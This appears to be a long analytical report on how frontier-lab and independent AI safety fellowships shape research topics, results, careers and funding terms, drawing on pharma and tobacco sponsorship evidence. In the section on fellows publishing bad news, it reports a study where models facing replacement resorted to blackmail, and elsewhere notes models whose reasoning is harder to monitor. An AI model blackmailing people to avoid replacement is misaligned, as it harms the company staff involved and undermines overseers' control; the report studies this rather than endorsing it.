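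Lindsey posted his update the day after Garg posted his count, so someone could repeat the count in late 2027 to see whether independent programmes had followed the labs' change of direction. If the long-term work had disappeared from streams led by lab staff but survived elsewhere, the labs' priorities would be the most likely cause. If it had declined everywhere, the evidence might have persuaded everyone to move away from it. The count would need finer tags than "interpretability", since both labs still work on the subject and have changed only their aims. Garg's count is also a slightly late baseline, because both teams had been changing course for about a year before they announced it.

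### Theory, and research about the labs

Purely theoretical research is hard to pursue on a lab's own fellowship. Anthropic rules it out by asking its safety fellows to work on "empirical research questions". OpenAI is less explicit, but the areas it has named are mostly practical, such as robustness, agent oversight and misuse.

Independent programmes do support theory. MATS lists it as a research track, and the Iliad Fellowship supports work such as CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a long essay on how circuits form in a network during training. Its author began by treating circuits as things that compete to survive training, and came to think that researchers first need a clearer definition of a circuit. That argument could keep other researchers from measuring the wrong thing, but it would be an unusual result for a fellowship that expects an experimental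 paper after four months.

Lab money is not the only reason theory is scarce. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, written by someone at MATS, describes "connectors", people who link exploratory theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Connectors can take years to train, and few employers advertise for them. According to the essay, MATS is a poor place to train them, because its research programme lasted only ten weeks and it chose scholars to suit established mentors. Philanthropists pay for nearly all of MATS, so a short programme with established mentors can favour familiar experimental work whoever funds it. OpenAI has helped pay for theoretical work through the Alignment Project, where it doesn't choose the projects.

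The labs' interests have also broadened. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a fundraising page written soon after the AI Safety Fund began, named interpretability on small models, resistance to attack, and alignment theory as areas that industry largely neglected. Anthropic now recruits fellows for interpretability and resistance to attack, but does not list alignment theory. The page also argued that labs did little to train newcomers, which was reasonable then but is plainly out of date. A philanthropist who chose projects from the page's list today would pay for some work that a lab would gladly fund.

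Labs do fund some governance research. Anthropic has a track for economics and policy, and Google DeepMind's research call on groups of AI agents covers markets and institutions. But neither Anthropic's safety areas nor OpenAI's named priorities mention research on the labs themselves, such as whether a company keeps its safety promises or what it asks legislators for. OpenAI's list includes "ethics", which might cover such research, but it would be risky for an applicant to assume so.

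Independent programmes offer far more places for policy research in general than lab fellowships do. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts leading programmes into a grid and puts the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships under technical research. Its policy entries are independent organisations such as the Institute for Law & AI. The grid is only a rough guide, because the author filled it in with Claude's help and calls the placements partly guesswork. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents about 36 fellows who did governance projects between January and April 2026. MATS has tracks in policy and strategy, technical governance and compute governance.

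None of this shows how many fellows study the labs critically. A governance fellow might examine Anthropic's lobbying or spend three months on export controls without mentioning the company. Independent programmes clearly offer more theory and policy research than the labs' own fellowships. They probably also produce more criticism of labs, but confirming that would require reading the finished papers.

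### Sponsors and research agendas in other industries

Other industries have paid outside scientists for much longer, and researchers have studied how this affects the scientists' choice of subject. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a study of alcohol companies' funding of early-career researchers, cites a scoping review of existing studies by Alice Fabbri and colleagues for the finding that industry money can move whole fields towards topics that serve commercial interests over public health. This finding concerns which questions people ask and provides little evidence about whether their answers are honest.

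A separate study by Fabbri and colleagues found that 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry concerned physical inactivity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Someone who read all of these projects would learn a lot about exercise and not much about what the sponsors sell, even though each project might have been excellent and lack of exercise does harm people's health. Measuring the distortion would also require the percentages for projects with other sponsors, since health researchers may favor exercise as a topic anyway.

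A new industry can start shaping a research agenda quickly. In November 2018, the month after Canada legalised recreational cannabis, two universities announced research chairs sponsored by cannabis companies, according to *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research*. The topics included the drug's medical potential and the genetics of growing it in cold climates. A chair lasts for years and its holder trains students, so the choice of topic can outlast the original gift. A four-month fellowship is a much smaller commitment, but it comes near the start of a career, when people are still deciding what they are good at.

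*Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies found a shift in university research towards companies' needs, while others found no significant shift. It also notes that both groups of studies relied on surveys, interviews or case studies, which is a weakness because scientists may not notice what has influenced them. Looking only at direct links between a company and a researcher also misses any effect the company has on people who never take its money. A survey that asked AI safety fellows whether their funder had influenced their choice of project would have both problems. A fellow who picked happily from a list of six projects would probably answer no, even if a seventh, unlisted project would have suited them better.

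It is risky to apply these findings to AI safety, for two reasons. A food company that sponsors research on exercise draws attention away from its product, while labs ask fellows to study how their products fail. The labs' commercial interests also overlap more with the public's, at least on questions such as how to stop a model from helping a criminal. So a lab may well draw researchers towards its own concerns without drawing them away from the study of dangers. The subjects most likely to be neglected are those that are of no use to a lab or that threaten it, plausibly including theory and the study of lab conduct.

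### Sponsored results

The best-measured effect of industry funding is on study results, and most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, covers 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies paid for in other ways. The review pools their figures as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in both groups, and a ratio of 1.27 means it was 27% more common among sponsored studies.

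| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

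If half of independent studies found that a product worked, these figures imply that about 64% of sponsored studies would. The authors rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Sponsored studies were also more likely to have conclusions that didn't match their results.

The sponsored studies were at least as rigorous by the usual measures, and their blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who got which treatment, was better. The reviewers concluded that the bias came from something the standard checks don't detect. One possible source is the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company, or with a different dose of the same drug. A lab could do the equivalent by testing a new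 safeguard only against its own previous one. The code and statistics could be sound, but the test wouldn't show whether a rival's safeguard was better.

Clinical trial sponsors have often been deeply involved in the research. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* in 2008 and 2009 with their protocols. Only one trial had its data entered by academic authors without the sponsor or a contractor taking part. An AI safety fellow usually has more control, since they run the experiments and hold the outputs, but their mentor works for the sponsor and helps interpret those outputs.

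The table's row on harms is the most relevant to AI safety, but also the weakest. It rests on four papers, and the reviewers rated the evidence as very low in quality. The interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, so sponsored studies might have reported favourable harms results much less often or much more often than other studies. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review found sponsored studies less likely to report harms. It also notes that less is known about basic science than about clinical trials. Much of fellows' work, such as tracing circuits, looks more like basic science.

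The drug evidence is therefore a reason to be wary when a lab's fellows find that the lab's own safeguard works. It is little help in judging a study where they find a new way for models to go wrong.

### Fellows who published bad news

Anthropic's fellows have published unfavorable findings about AI models, including Anthropic's own. In one project, they helped test 16 frontier models from several companies, including Claude. The researchers put each model in a simulated company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. In some versions, the model received information that the company was about to replace it, or that its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from across the industry responded with harmful acts, including blackmail.

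This counts against the simplest form of the dependence hypothesis, in which a lab pays for reassurance. The project needed Anthropic's mentors, and the company didn't suppress the result. It even describes it on the page where it recruits new fellows. The work on smart contracts was similarly uncomfortable, because it showed that AI agents could already find and exploit flaws for profit.

But these results hurt Anthropic less than they might seem to. Its competitors' models misbehaved too, so customers had no obvious reason to leave. The findings also support what the company has always told the public, that advanced AI is dangerous and careful developers should study it. Transformer argues that AI companies use such warnings to their advantage by presenting themselves as the ones who will build it safely. Even if that view is too cynical, Anthropic can't have found the results very damaging,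 since it advertises them to applicants.

The blackmail study shows that fellows can report alarming behaviour that many companies' models share. A finding that only Claude had a serious fault would be stronger evidence of independence, particularly if it came out shortly before a product launch. So would a fellow's paper arguing that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy. Fellows may be equally free to publish work like this, but we can't tell from the blackmail study.

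Unpublished work is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 fellows each finish a project, and 40 of the projects reflect badly on the lab. If the lab treats all the projects alike and 64% get published, readers will see 64 papers, about 26 of them unfavourable. Now suppose the lab makes unfavourable work harder to publish, so that 80% of favourable projects come out but only 40% of unfavourable ones. Readers will again see 64 papers, but 48 will be favourable and 16 unfavourable.

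The overall publication rate is the same, and close to Anthropic's real figure of more than 65%. Sixteen critical papers would also seem like plenty to anyone who didn't know to expect 26. This example is invented, and Anthropic may treat every project alike. To find out whether it does, an outsider would need a list of the projects fellows started, including the ones they dropped.

Even that list would leave out projects nobody proposed. A former OpenAI employee, whom Transformer quotes anonymously, remembers policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications and commenting mostly on how a paper would look. "It definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he says, because researchers don't want to spend months on something they may not be able to publish. This is one person's account of rules for staff, and fellows may work under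 lighter ones. But it does explain how control over results can also limit which questions are studied. After a few papers have had a hard time in review, people stop suggesting similar ones.

### The comparison with tobacco

The harshest comparison in this debate is with tobacco companies, which spent heavily on outside scientists while hiding what they knew about smoking. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) identified four aims behind that spending: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to influence the questions scientists asked, and to find sympathetic academics. They then looked for similar behaviour among large technology companies, among which they counted OpenAI.

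The tobacco companies' research council boasted in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million and produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, would not fund proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported. A company can use research money in this way even if the money doesn't affect any scientist's findings.

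There is also a documented case of a funder punishing criticism. Imperial Tobacco, which had regularly supported the annual conference of the University of Toronto's law faculty, withheld its money after students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A few cases like this are enough to make a programme director who depends on one company careful about what fellows say in public.

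On the technology side, Abdalla and Abdalla mostly document the companies' presence. They examined workshops on ethics and fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had an organiser with a current or recent link to a large technology company, and the exception featured the heads of AI at four banks. They did not compare what people with company ties said with what others said, so their findings don't measure influence over questions or criticism, though the links make such influence easy to imagine.

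They do not claim that technology companies set out to distort research, because the tobacco companies' intentions came out only through litigation. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, so that readers would look harder at funding they had come to accept. That is a fair tactic in an essay, but it is a poor reason to expect the two industries to behave alike.

The tobacco comparison fails for fellowships on the most important point, because the tobacco council avoided research on the danger of its sponsors' product, while Anthropic asks fellows to build models with dangerous flaws in order to study them. The lesson about criticism applies better, because it depends only on one side having money the other needs. No similar case of a frontier lab punishing a training programme has come to light. But the labs' fellowships are at most two years old, and litigation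 took until 1998 to uncover the motives behind a tobacco campaign that began in 1954.

### Paying experts to improve Claude

Some of Anthropic's newer fellowships raise a different worry about what gets studied, because they pay people to make Claude more capable. The clearest case is the Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship, which pays 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as a safety fellowship. Anthropic suggests in the posting that a policy scholar might write tasks in regulatory and cost-benefit analysis, with a scoring guide, and that a legal scholar might build datasets on AI law.

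There is a serious safety argument for this. AI systems already do much of the research at the leading labs. If they improve at code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but stay poor at questions of judgement, they will speed up AI development more than they help people decide what to do about it. A philosopher who finds that Claude reasons badly about a hard ethical case has also learned something about safety, however the company responds.

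The counter-argument also starts from the lack of checkable answers. When nobody can verify an answer, training rewards whatever experts score highly, so a model may learn to impress them without reasoning any better. Scalable oversight is meant to solve this problem, but fellows who write careless scoring guides could make it worse. Better judgement also makes a model a better product. Rivals will try to match it, so a safety gain at one company may speed up progress at all of them.

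A fellowship can also take up the time of experts in law and policy, who are among the people best placed to examine what labs do. They can still do that after four months of writing test questions for Claude, but they will have spent those months on Anthropic's needs and got to know its staff. If Anthropic took 20 such fellows, it would probably be hiring a noticeable share of the legal and policy scholars who know both their own field and AI well.

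A funder can sort these projects by asking how useful each would be if it never improved Claude. A regulator could still use a public test of legal reasoning that anyone can run on any company's model, but a private training environment would be almost useless. By this standard, some of the reinforcement learning work in Anthropic's other tracks counts as safety research, and much of the conceptual reasoning work probably doesn't, unless the company publishes what the fellows make.

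These fellowship places may not have displaced any safety research. Anthropic expanded its safety cohorts in the same year, and it might otherwise have hired the same experts as contractors. The main harm may be that a foundation mistakes a company's total number of fellows for its number of safety researchers, and concludes that the field needs less help than it does.

### Whether the labs choose well

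A lab's influence over research would matter less if the lab chose good questions, and there is reason to think labs often do, because they see new models months before anyone else. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can no longer catch bad behaviour by reading what a model writes, they need methods that inspect its internal activity, and fellows who work on those methods now could be ready when the problem gets worse. An outsider choosing topics from published papers might not see the need until much later.

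The argument works best for faults in models. It is weaker for misconduct by labs, because they have no special insight into their own misconduct and have a reason to overlook it. Even with models, labs aren't always the first to see the faults. One of the two investigations that Lindsey cites concerns a Claude model's behaviour in a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI.

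A good research priority for a lab may be the wrong one for an outsider. Methods for inspecting Claude's internal activity are important, but a fellow without access to Claude's weights has to develop them on an open-source model and hope they transfer, while Anthropic's employees can test them on Claude directly. A fellow might contribute more by studying something the lab has no time for, which is the reason OpenAI gave for supporting theoretical work elsewhere. Labs' knowledge is therefore a good reason for them to publish the problems they find, but a weaker one for letting them fill most of the training places.

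Philanthropists also steer research. Coefficient has paid for nearly all of MATS, and its staff mentor on Astra. Transformer describes a close-knit group of donors, many with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Researchers, grantmakers and lab employees in Berkeley and San Francisco share offices, friends and sometimes homes. The article quotes a group of researchers who fear that this community may be too ready to see "rogue" behaviour in AI systems, because concern about such behaviour brought its members together. If they are right, philanthropic money could bias results towards alarming findings. Lab money might not correct that bias, since many leaders of the labs' safety teams come from the same community.

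The two kinds of donor therefore tend to favour similar research, just as their finances tend to rise and fall together. A programme funded by Coefficient that also takes money from Anthropic may gain a second source of income but very little new variety in its research. It might gain more variety from a government, or from a foundation that came to AI through law or labour rights and has never had much interest in rogue models.

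The donors differ most in what they stand to lose from criticism. A paper on Anthropic's safety record threatens the company's business, but it threatens Coefficient much less, even though the foundation's main donor has invested in Anthropic. Coefficient has more reason to dislike criticism of its own influence, and there is at least one sign that it tolerates some. It is the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in the article that criticised the field's donors.

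## Testing what the fellowships do to careers and to the supply of independent researchers

A donor can change a field by changing where people work after their fellowships, even without influencing anyone's research. Anthropic would mostly be training its own staff if nearly all of its fellows stayed at the company, but if most left for nonprofits, universities and governments, it would be paying to train people who might one day examine it.

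### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published both an offer rate and a joining rate for its fellows, and the two are easy to confuse. In a posting for cohorts starting in July 2026, it said that over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts had received a full-time offer. By the autumn, it was reporting that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full time on AI safety. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that hiring has slowed, because some people turn offers down. If 40% of fellows get an offer and seven in eight accept, 35% will join.

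The 40% is also based on fewer than 50 fellows, the number who had taken part by the end of 2025. It probably represents about 20 offers, so two more or two fewer would have changed the rate by about four percentage points.

The number who joined is harder to estimate. If all of Anthropic's 200 or so fellows had finished, 35% of them would be 70 people. But the rate covers only past cohorts, and the July cohort was still at work when Anthropic published the figure. If 75 of the 200 were in that cohort, 35% of the remaining 125 would be about 44 people. Anthropic has therefore probably hired about 45 to 70 of its fellows.

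Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs at other organisations, but it gives no number. If 80% of its fellows stay in AI safety, the rate MATS reports for its alumni, then 45% would be working on safety elsewhere, compared with 35% at Anthropic. That 45% would be 56 to 90 people, though some of them would be at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic could therefore hire a large share of its fellows and still supply many researchers to the rest of the field. It could settle the matter by publishing where the other 65% went.

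OpenAI has no hiring rate yet, since its first fellows do not finish until February 2027.

### Where the alumni of independent programmes work

MATS reported in an announcement that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. In another notice for the same application round, MATS explained that these percentages cover only alumni who graduated before 2025, so they shouldn't be applied to the total of 446 fellows given in the announcement. The earlier alumni have had at least a year to find a job or start a company, and newer alumni may not have done as well yet.

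Other independent programmes seem to do about as well at keeping people in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected 647 profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and Pivotal, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. Clay calls this result directional. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field may be less likely to mention it, which would make the rate too high.

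When a commenter asked how many alumni had gone to frontier labs, Clay estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at a lab outside its safety teams. He had not counted those on the safety teams, which is the number a funder most needs for a comparison with Anthropic's fellowship. If 80% of alumni work in AI safety and most of those are at nonprofits, as he found, fewer than 40% of all alumni can be on labs' safety teams. The true share must be lower, because those working in AI safety outside nonprofits also include people in government and at smaller companies.

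The frontier-lab figures in MATS's own alumni survey are unreliable. They imply that about 81% of the 106 alumni whose answers MATS tabulated had an affiliation with a frontier lab, while 95% had one with an AI safety organisation. MATS does not define either term, and the survey was voluntary, so it attracted the most engaged and successful alumni. An 81% share would also be a large change from late 2024, when MATS found no clear case of a scholar in its spring extension reaching a frontier lab as planned.

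| Outcome | Anthropic fellows | MATS alumni from before 2025 | Alumni of nine independent fellowships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in AI safety | Not published | About 80% | About 80% |
| Work on safety at a frontier lab | Over 35% at Anthropic alone | No usable figure | Below 40% |
| Work at a frontier lab in another role | Not published | No usable figure | About 4.5% |
| Co-founded an AI safety organisation | Not published | About 10% | Not published |

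### Fellows who would have entered the field anyway

None of these rates measures what a fellowship achieves, because the programmes pick people who were likely to succeed without it. For Anthropic's acceptance rate, there is only the rough estimate of 1.6% that Larkin cites. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. People selected from that much competition probably had other ways into the field.

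Suppose that of 100 fellows, 80 go on to work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so anyway. The fellowship has added 20 researchers, one for every five places. At Anthropic's $127,000 per fellow, each additional researcher costs $635,000. If 70 would have entered the field anyway, the cost doubles to $1.27 million. The success rate is 80% in both cases, so a donor can't use it to tell which is closer to the truth. These figures leave out the value of the fellows' research.

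In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV may only help a fellow win a job that another good applicant would have taken, in which case the fellow gains much more than the field does.

A better test would compare the later careers of applicants who were narrowly accepted with those of applicants who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be similar in ability and motivation, so any difference in their careers would be mostly due to the programme.

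MATS has the data to try this, but it would have to choose the right cut-off. In summer 2026 it used AI-graded scores to decide which applicants could go on to apply to individual mentors. Comparing applicants just above and just below that cut-off would show little about the fellowship's effects, because even those who barely passed almost never got an offer.

The waiting list is much more promising. Mentors ranked 189 applicants, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on the list. Chance probably decided many of the close cases. In an analysis of five cohorts, MATS (2026) found that applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but were almost unrelated to how well fellows then performed. MATS could calculate these relationships only for people it had admitted,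 which tends to make any test look less useful than it is. Even so, many people on the waiting list were probably as good as some of those who got places.

One cohort would be too small to give a clear answer. If each group had 40 people, and 80% of fellows and 60% of the others were working in AI safety two years later, the margin of error on that 20-point difference would also be about 20 percentage points, so the effect would barely be distinguishable from zero. Four such cohorts would halve the margin. MATS would also have to track down people it had turned away, who have less reason to answer a survey. Some of them would by then have been through Astra or Anthropic's programme, so the study would measure how much better a MATS place is than the next best option, which would still be useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for more places.

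To isolate the effect of lab money, a researcher would need to compare people who had offers from both Anthropic and an independent programme and chose differently. Economists have studied elite colleges in a similar way, by comparing students with similar applications and admissions. *Elite Schools and Opting-In* (Ge, Isaac and Miller, 2018) found that the apparent benefit of a more selective college to men's earnings disappeared after accounting for selection in this way. The same could be true of a selective fellowship. But people may turn down Anthropic's pay because they already intend to work outside the labs, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute that preference to the independent programme.

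### The gap in pay

Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS pays. The table shows the stipends on the same basis and includes the MATS Residency, which is for more experienced researchers.

| Programme | Pay per week | Length | Total pay | Also provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 | 4 months | About $66,700 | Benefits that vary by country |
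| Astra Fellowship | About $1,940 | 5 months | $42,000 | Help with visas |
| MATS | $1,250 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | Housing, meals and travel |
| MATS Residency | About $2,980–$5,480 | 6–24 months | $77,500–$570,000 | Benefits, visa support and up to $25,000 for relocation |

Over 12 weeks, an Anthropic fellow earns $31,200 more than a MATS fellow. If the housing, meals and travel that MATS provides are worth $1,000 a week, the gap falls to $19,200. MATS can also support fellows for longer, since about 75% of them continue on a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

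Higher pay at the labs' fellowships could draw applicants away from independent programmes, or it could bring in people who would never have applied to one. Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, and MATS's to $65,000 plus housing and food. A recent graduate might accept either, while an engineer with a mortgage and two children might consider only Anthropic's. The field would gain a researcher if that engineer moved into safety research.

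So far, MATS does not seem to be running short of applicants. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists completed applications for five successive cohorts as 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210. Applications rose by 71% in the last of these rounds, which closed in January 2026, when Anthropic was already advertising its higher stipend. They might have risen further without Anthropic's offer, or Anthropic's publicity might have encouraged people to apply to other fellowships too.

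The total number of applicants could grow even while fewer of the most qualified apply. In the same data, the share of applicants with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% in the last round. But the education levels listed for that round add up to only 75%, and some or all of the missing quarter could have doctorates, so the fall is too uncertain to attribute to Anthropic.

Mentors' ratings of MATS fellows are a more direct sign of quality. The average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026, which suggests that Anthropic's early cohorts did MATS little harm. However, mentors may judge fellows against one another and so give similar averages every time, and Anthropic's programme was still small then. The ratings for the summer and autumn 2026 cohorts will be a better test, because Anthropic took more than 150 fellows that year.

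When a strong applicant chooses Anthropic, MATS can offer the place to someone on its waiting list. MATS then loses only the difference between the two, which is probably small on average if applications are such poor predictors. The loss could be much larger when the person who chose Anthropic would have founded an organization like Apollo Research. Many applicants don't have this choice, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas, while MATS accepts all nationalities and about half its fellows are international. MATS has published how many people it offered places, but to measure the loss, it would also need to report how many declined and where they went.

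### Whether safety researchers should work at the labs

Anthropic has hired 45 to 70 fellows. Whether this is the fellowship's main success or its main drawback depends on whether safety researchers do more good inside the labs than outside them. People began arguing about this publicly in autumn 2026.

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that people who care about safety should take safety jobs at frontier labs. In Halberstadt's view, refusing such a job does not slow a lab down, because an equally talented engineer who is unconcerned about existential risk will take it. A concerned researcher can steer the work towards methods that might still be useful for much more capable systems, and can influence decisions from within. Halberstadt recommends that people announce in advance what would make them resign.

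MATS's Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that AI safety organisations have mostly wanted "iterators", people who develop an existing line of research through experiments. Fellowships suit this need well, because a fellow who has spent four months doing that under a lab's own researcher has already shown the lab most of what it wants to know about a candidate. Kidd thinks the demand is starting to change as organisations grow and AI coding agents take over more of the engineering.

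But Halberstadt's claim that labs can easily replace a safety researcher is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's spending. The company spends roughly $360,000 on fellowships for every fellow it hires. Part of that money funds research, but a company with plenty of equally good applicants would have less reason to spend so much. If good safety researchers are scarce, a lab loses something when one turns it down. The two sides disagree about whether that loss slows the race or just makes the next model less safe.

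Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, thinks people who prioritize safety should leave the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter of 8 October 2026 to researchers he had trained or influenced, he accepts that there are real reasons to stay, particularly access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the labs' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the labs' argument that they must keep going because a rival company or China would otherwise get there first. He admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and asks lab employees to consider whether they are doing the same.

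Bengio also wants to hire. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and that he and others like him lack time and people. He therefore has an interest in the outcome, as the labs do, but his appeal is more practical than a call to resign on principle because he is offering researchers somewhere else to work.

Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic shows that people who work at labs can later become independent researchers. Benton, whom Anthropic had listed as a possible mentor for its fellows, left its safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that the public can't see what happens inside these companies.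 He wants to show that independent checks are possible, and his experience at Anthropic presumably makes him better at checking a lab. We can't infer from one case how often people make this move, and a fair count would include moves from independent organisations to labs.

The writer Scott Alexander replied to calls for AI company employees to resign with an essay against what he called SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* before disputing it. Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development but thinks it probably won't happen. In that case, he argues, much of the remaining hope lies with companies that take alignment seriously, and those companies will be in a worse position if their most concerned employees have left.

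Mowshowitz agrees that this is Alexander's strongest point but disagrees about resignations, which he thinks obviously help to raise the alarm. He expects reasonable versions of the strategy to improve the odds even if no pause comes. He also thinks people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, objects to the plan Alexander wants to preserve, in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin argues that in practice this is the same as the openly nationalistic case for racing ahead, because both assume that "we are the good guys".

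Much of this debate is about employees and applies only partly to fellows. Few people will notice when a fellow declines a job, whereas a resignation can make news. Halberstadt uses this point to argue for taking the job, since an insider can still resign later, perhaps with colleagues. That argument is weaker if people become less willing to leave as they settle in. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted the race and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. An undecided fellow may find it easier to choose an independent post before taking a lab salary than after.

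### Paying people to stay independent

For some researchers, this choice has been mainly about money. During the 2023 funding shortage, a Long-Term Future Fund manager argued that the lack of grants was probably sending more people to Anthropic. He knew of people interviewing for jobs on its capabilities teams, which make models more powerful, because they wanted some security and a job at least close to safety. He suspected that many applicants he wanted to fund would be less likely to join a lab if they got a grant. He had turned down an offer from Anthropic himself. Someone replied that it was strange to want a job merely close to safety without social pressure, and asked whether better career advice might help.

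The manager's account was based on conversations in an unusually bad year, and he worked for a fund that needed donations. Philanthropic money has since grown enormously. If he was right, a smaller share of good researchers should now be joining labs for lack of an alternative, but nobody has published figures that would show this.

Earlier MATS data suggest that the shortage was partly a shortage of jobs. In 2024, 29% of alumni who answered a survey were doing alignment research independently and 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, according to the *MATS alumni impact analysis*. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 33% of scholars in that spring's extension programme were doing independent research, 6% were at technical safety organisations and 17% had no job by December. The percentages suggest a group of only about 18 people, so the 6% was probably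 one person. Most of the group had hoped to join a frontier lab, so some of the independent researchers would probably have taken a lab job if offered one.

The MATS Residency is meant to make independent research a better long-term option. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year and sets no fixed limit on compute. Residents must spend at least a third of their time in person at a MATS office in Berkeley, London or Washington. Larkin describes three tracks. "Bridge" includes help with finding the next job, "Anchor" supports longer independent agendas, and "Incubation" can lead to fundraising for a new organisation.

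These salaries remove most of the financial reason to prefer a lab fellowship, since Anthropic's stipend falls within the same range. They are still well below the $350,000 to $500,000 a year that Anthropic offers its own residents. A permanent lab job differs more in security than in pay. It has no end date, while a resident on these salaries is paid for at most two years, though that is longer than the few months a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant once covered. Someone who finishes the Anchor track in 2029 will need another grant or an employer, and the employer with vacancies may be a lab.

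MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. If all of them stayed for a full year, their salaries would cost $4.7 million to $8.6 million. Thirty people is roughly half the number that Anthropic appears to have hired from its fellowship since the first cohort finished in 2025. The Residency could therefore noticeably increase the supply of experienced independent researchers, particularly if the Incubation track produces organisations that hire others. But it can take only a small share of the people who now finish fellowships each year, and it is aimed at people who already have their own research agenda. Most new fellows don't, and they will still choose among the jobs open at labs, nonprofits and governments when their stipends run out.

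## Setting terms for taking or giving lab money

A programme director has the most influence over a lab before signing the grant agreement, because afterwards the fellows' places depend on the money. The size of the grant is the first thing to settle, since it determines how much the other terms matter.

### How large a share to accept

Suppose a programme trains 100 fellows a year. Its staff and offices cost $2 million and each fellow costs $40,000, so it spends $6 million. A lab offers $1.5 million of that. If the lab later withdrew and nobody replaced it, the programme could still train 62 fellows. If the lab had been paying half the budget, the programme could train only 25. If it had been paying two-thirds, the remaining money would cover the staff and offices but no fellows.

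A director can therefore consider taking a quarter of the program's funding from a lab, but should refuse any share whose loss would cancel a cohort. The lab's share can also grow even if its gift does not. If a philanthropist withdrew another $1.5 million, the lab would be paying a third of what was left. The clearest sign that the share is too large is a director who treats renewal as certain, for example by signing a lease that only the lab's money can cover.

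Some organisations take no cash from labs. METR, which independently assesses AI risks, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*. It allowed gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, provided these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

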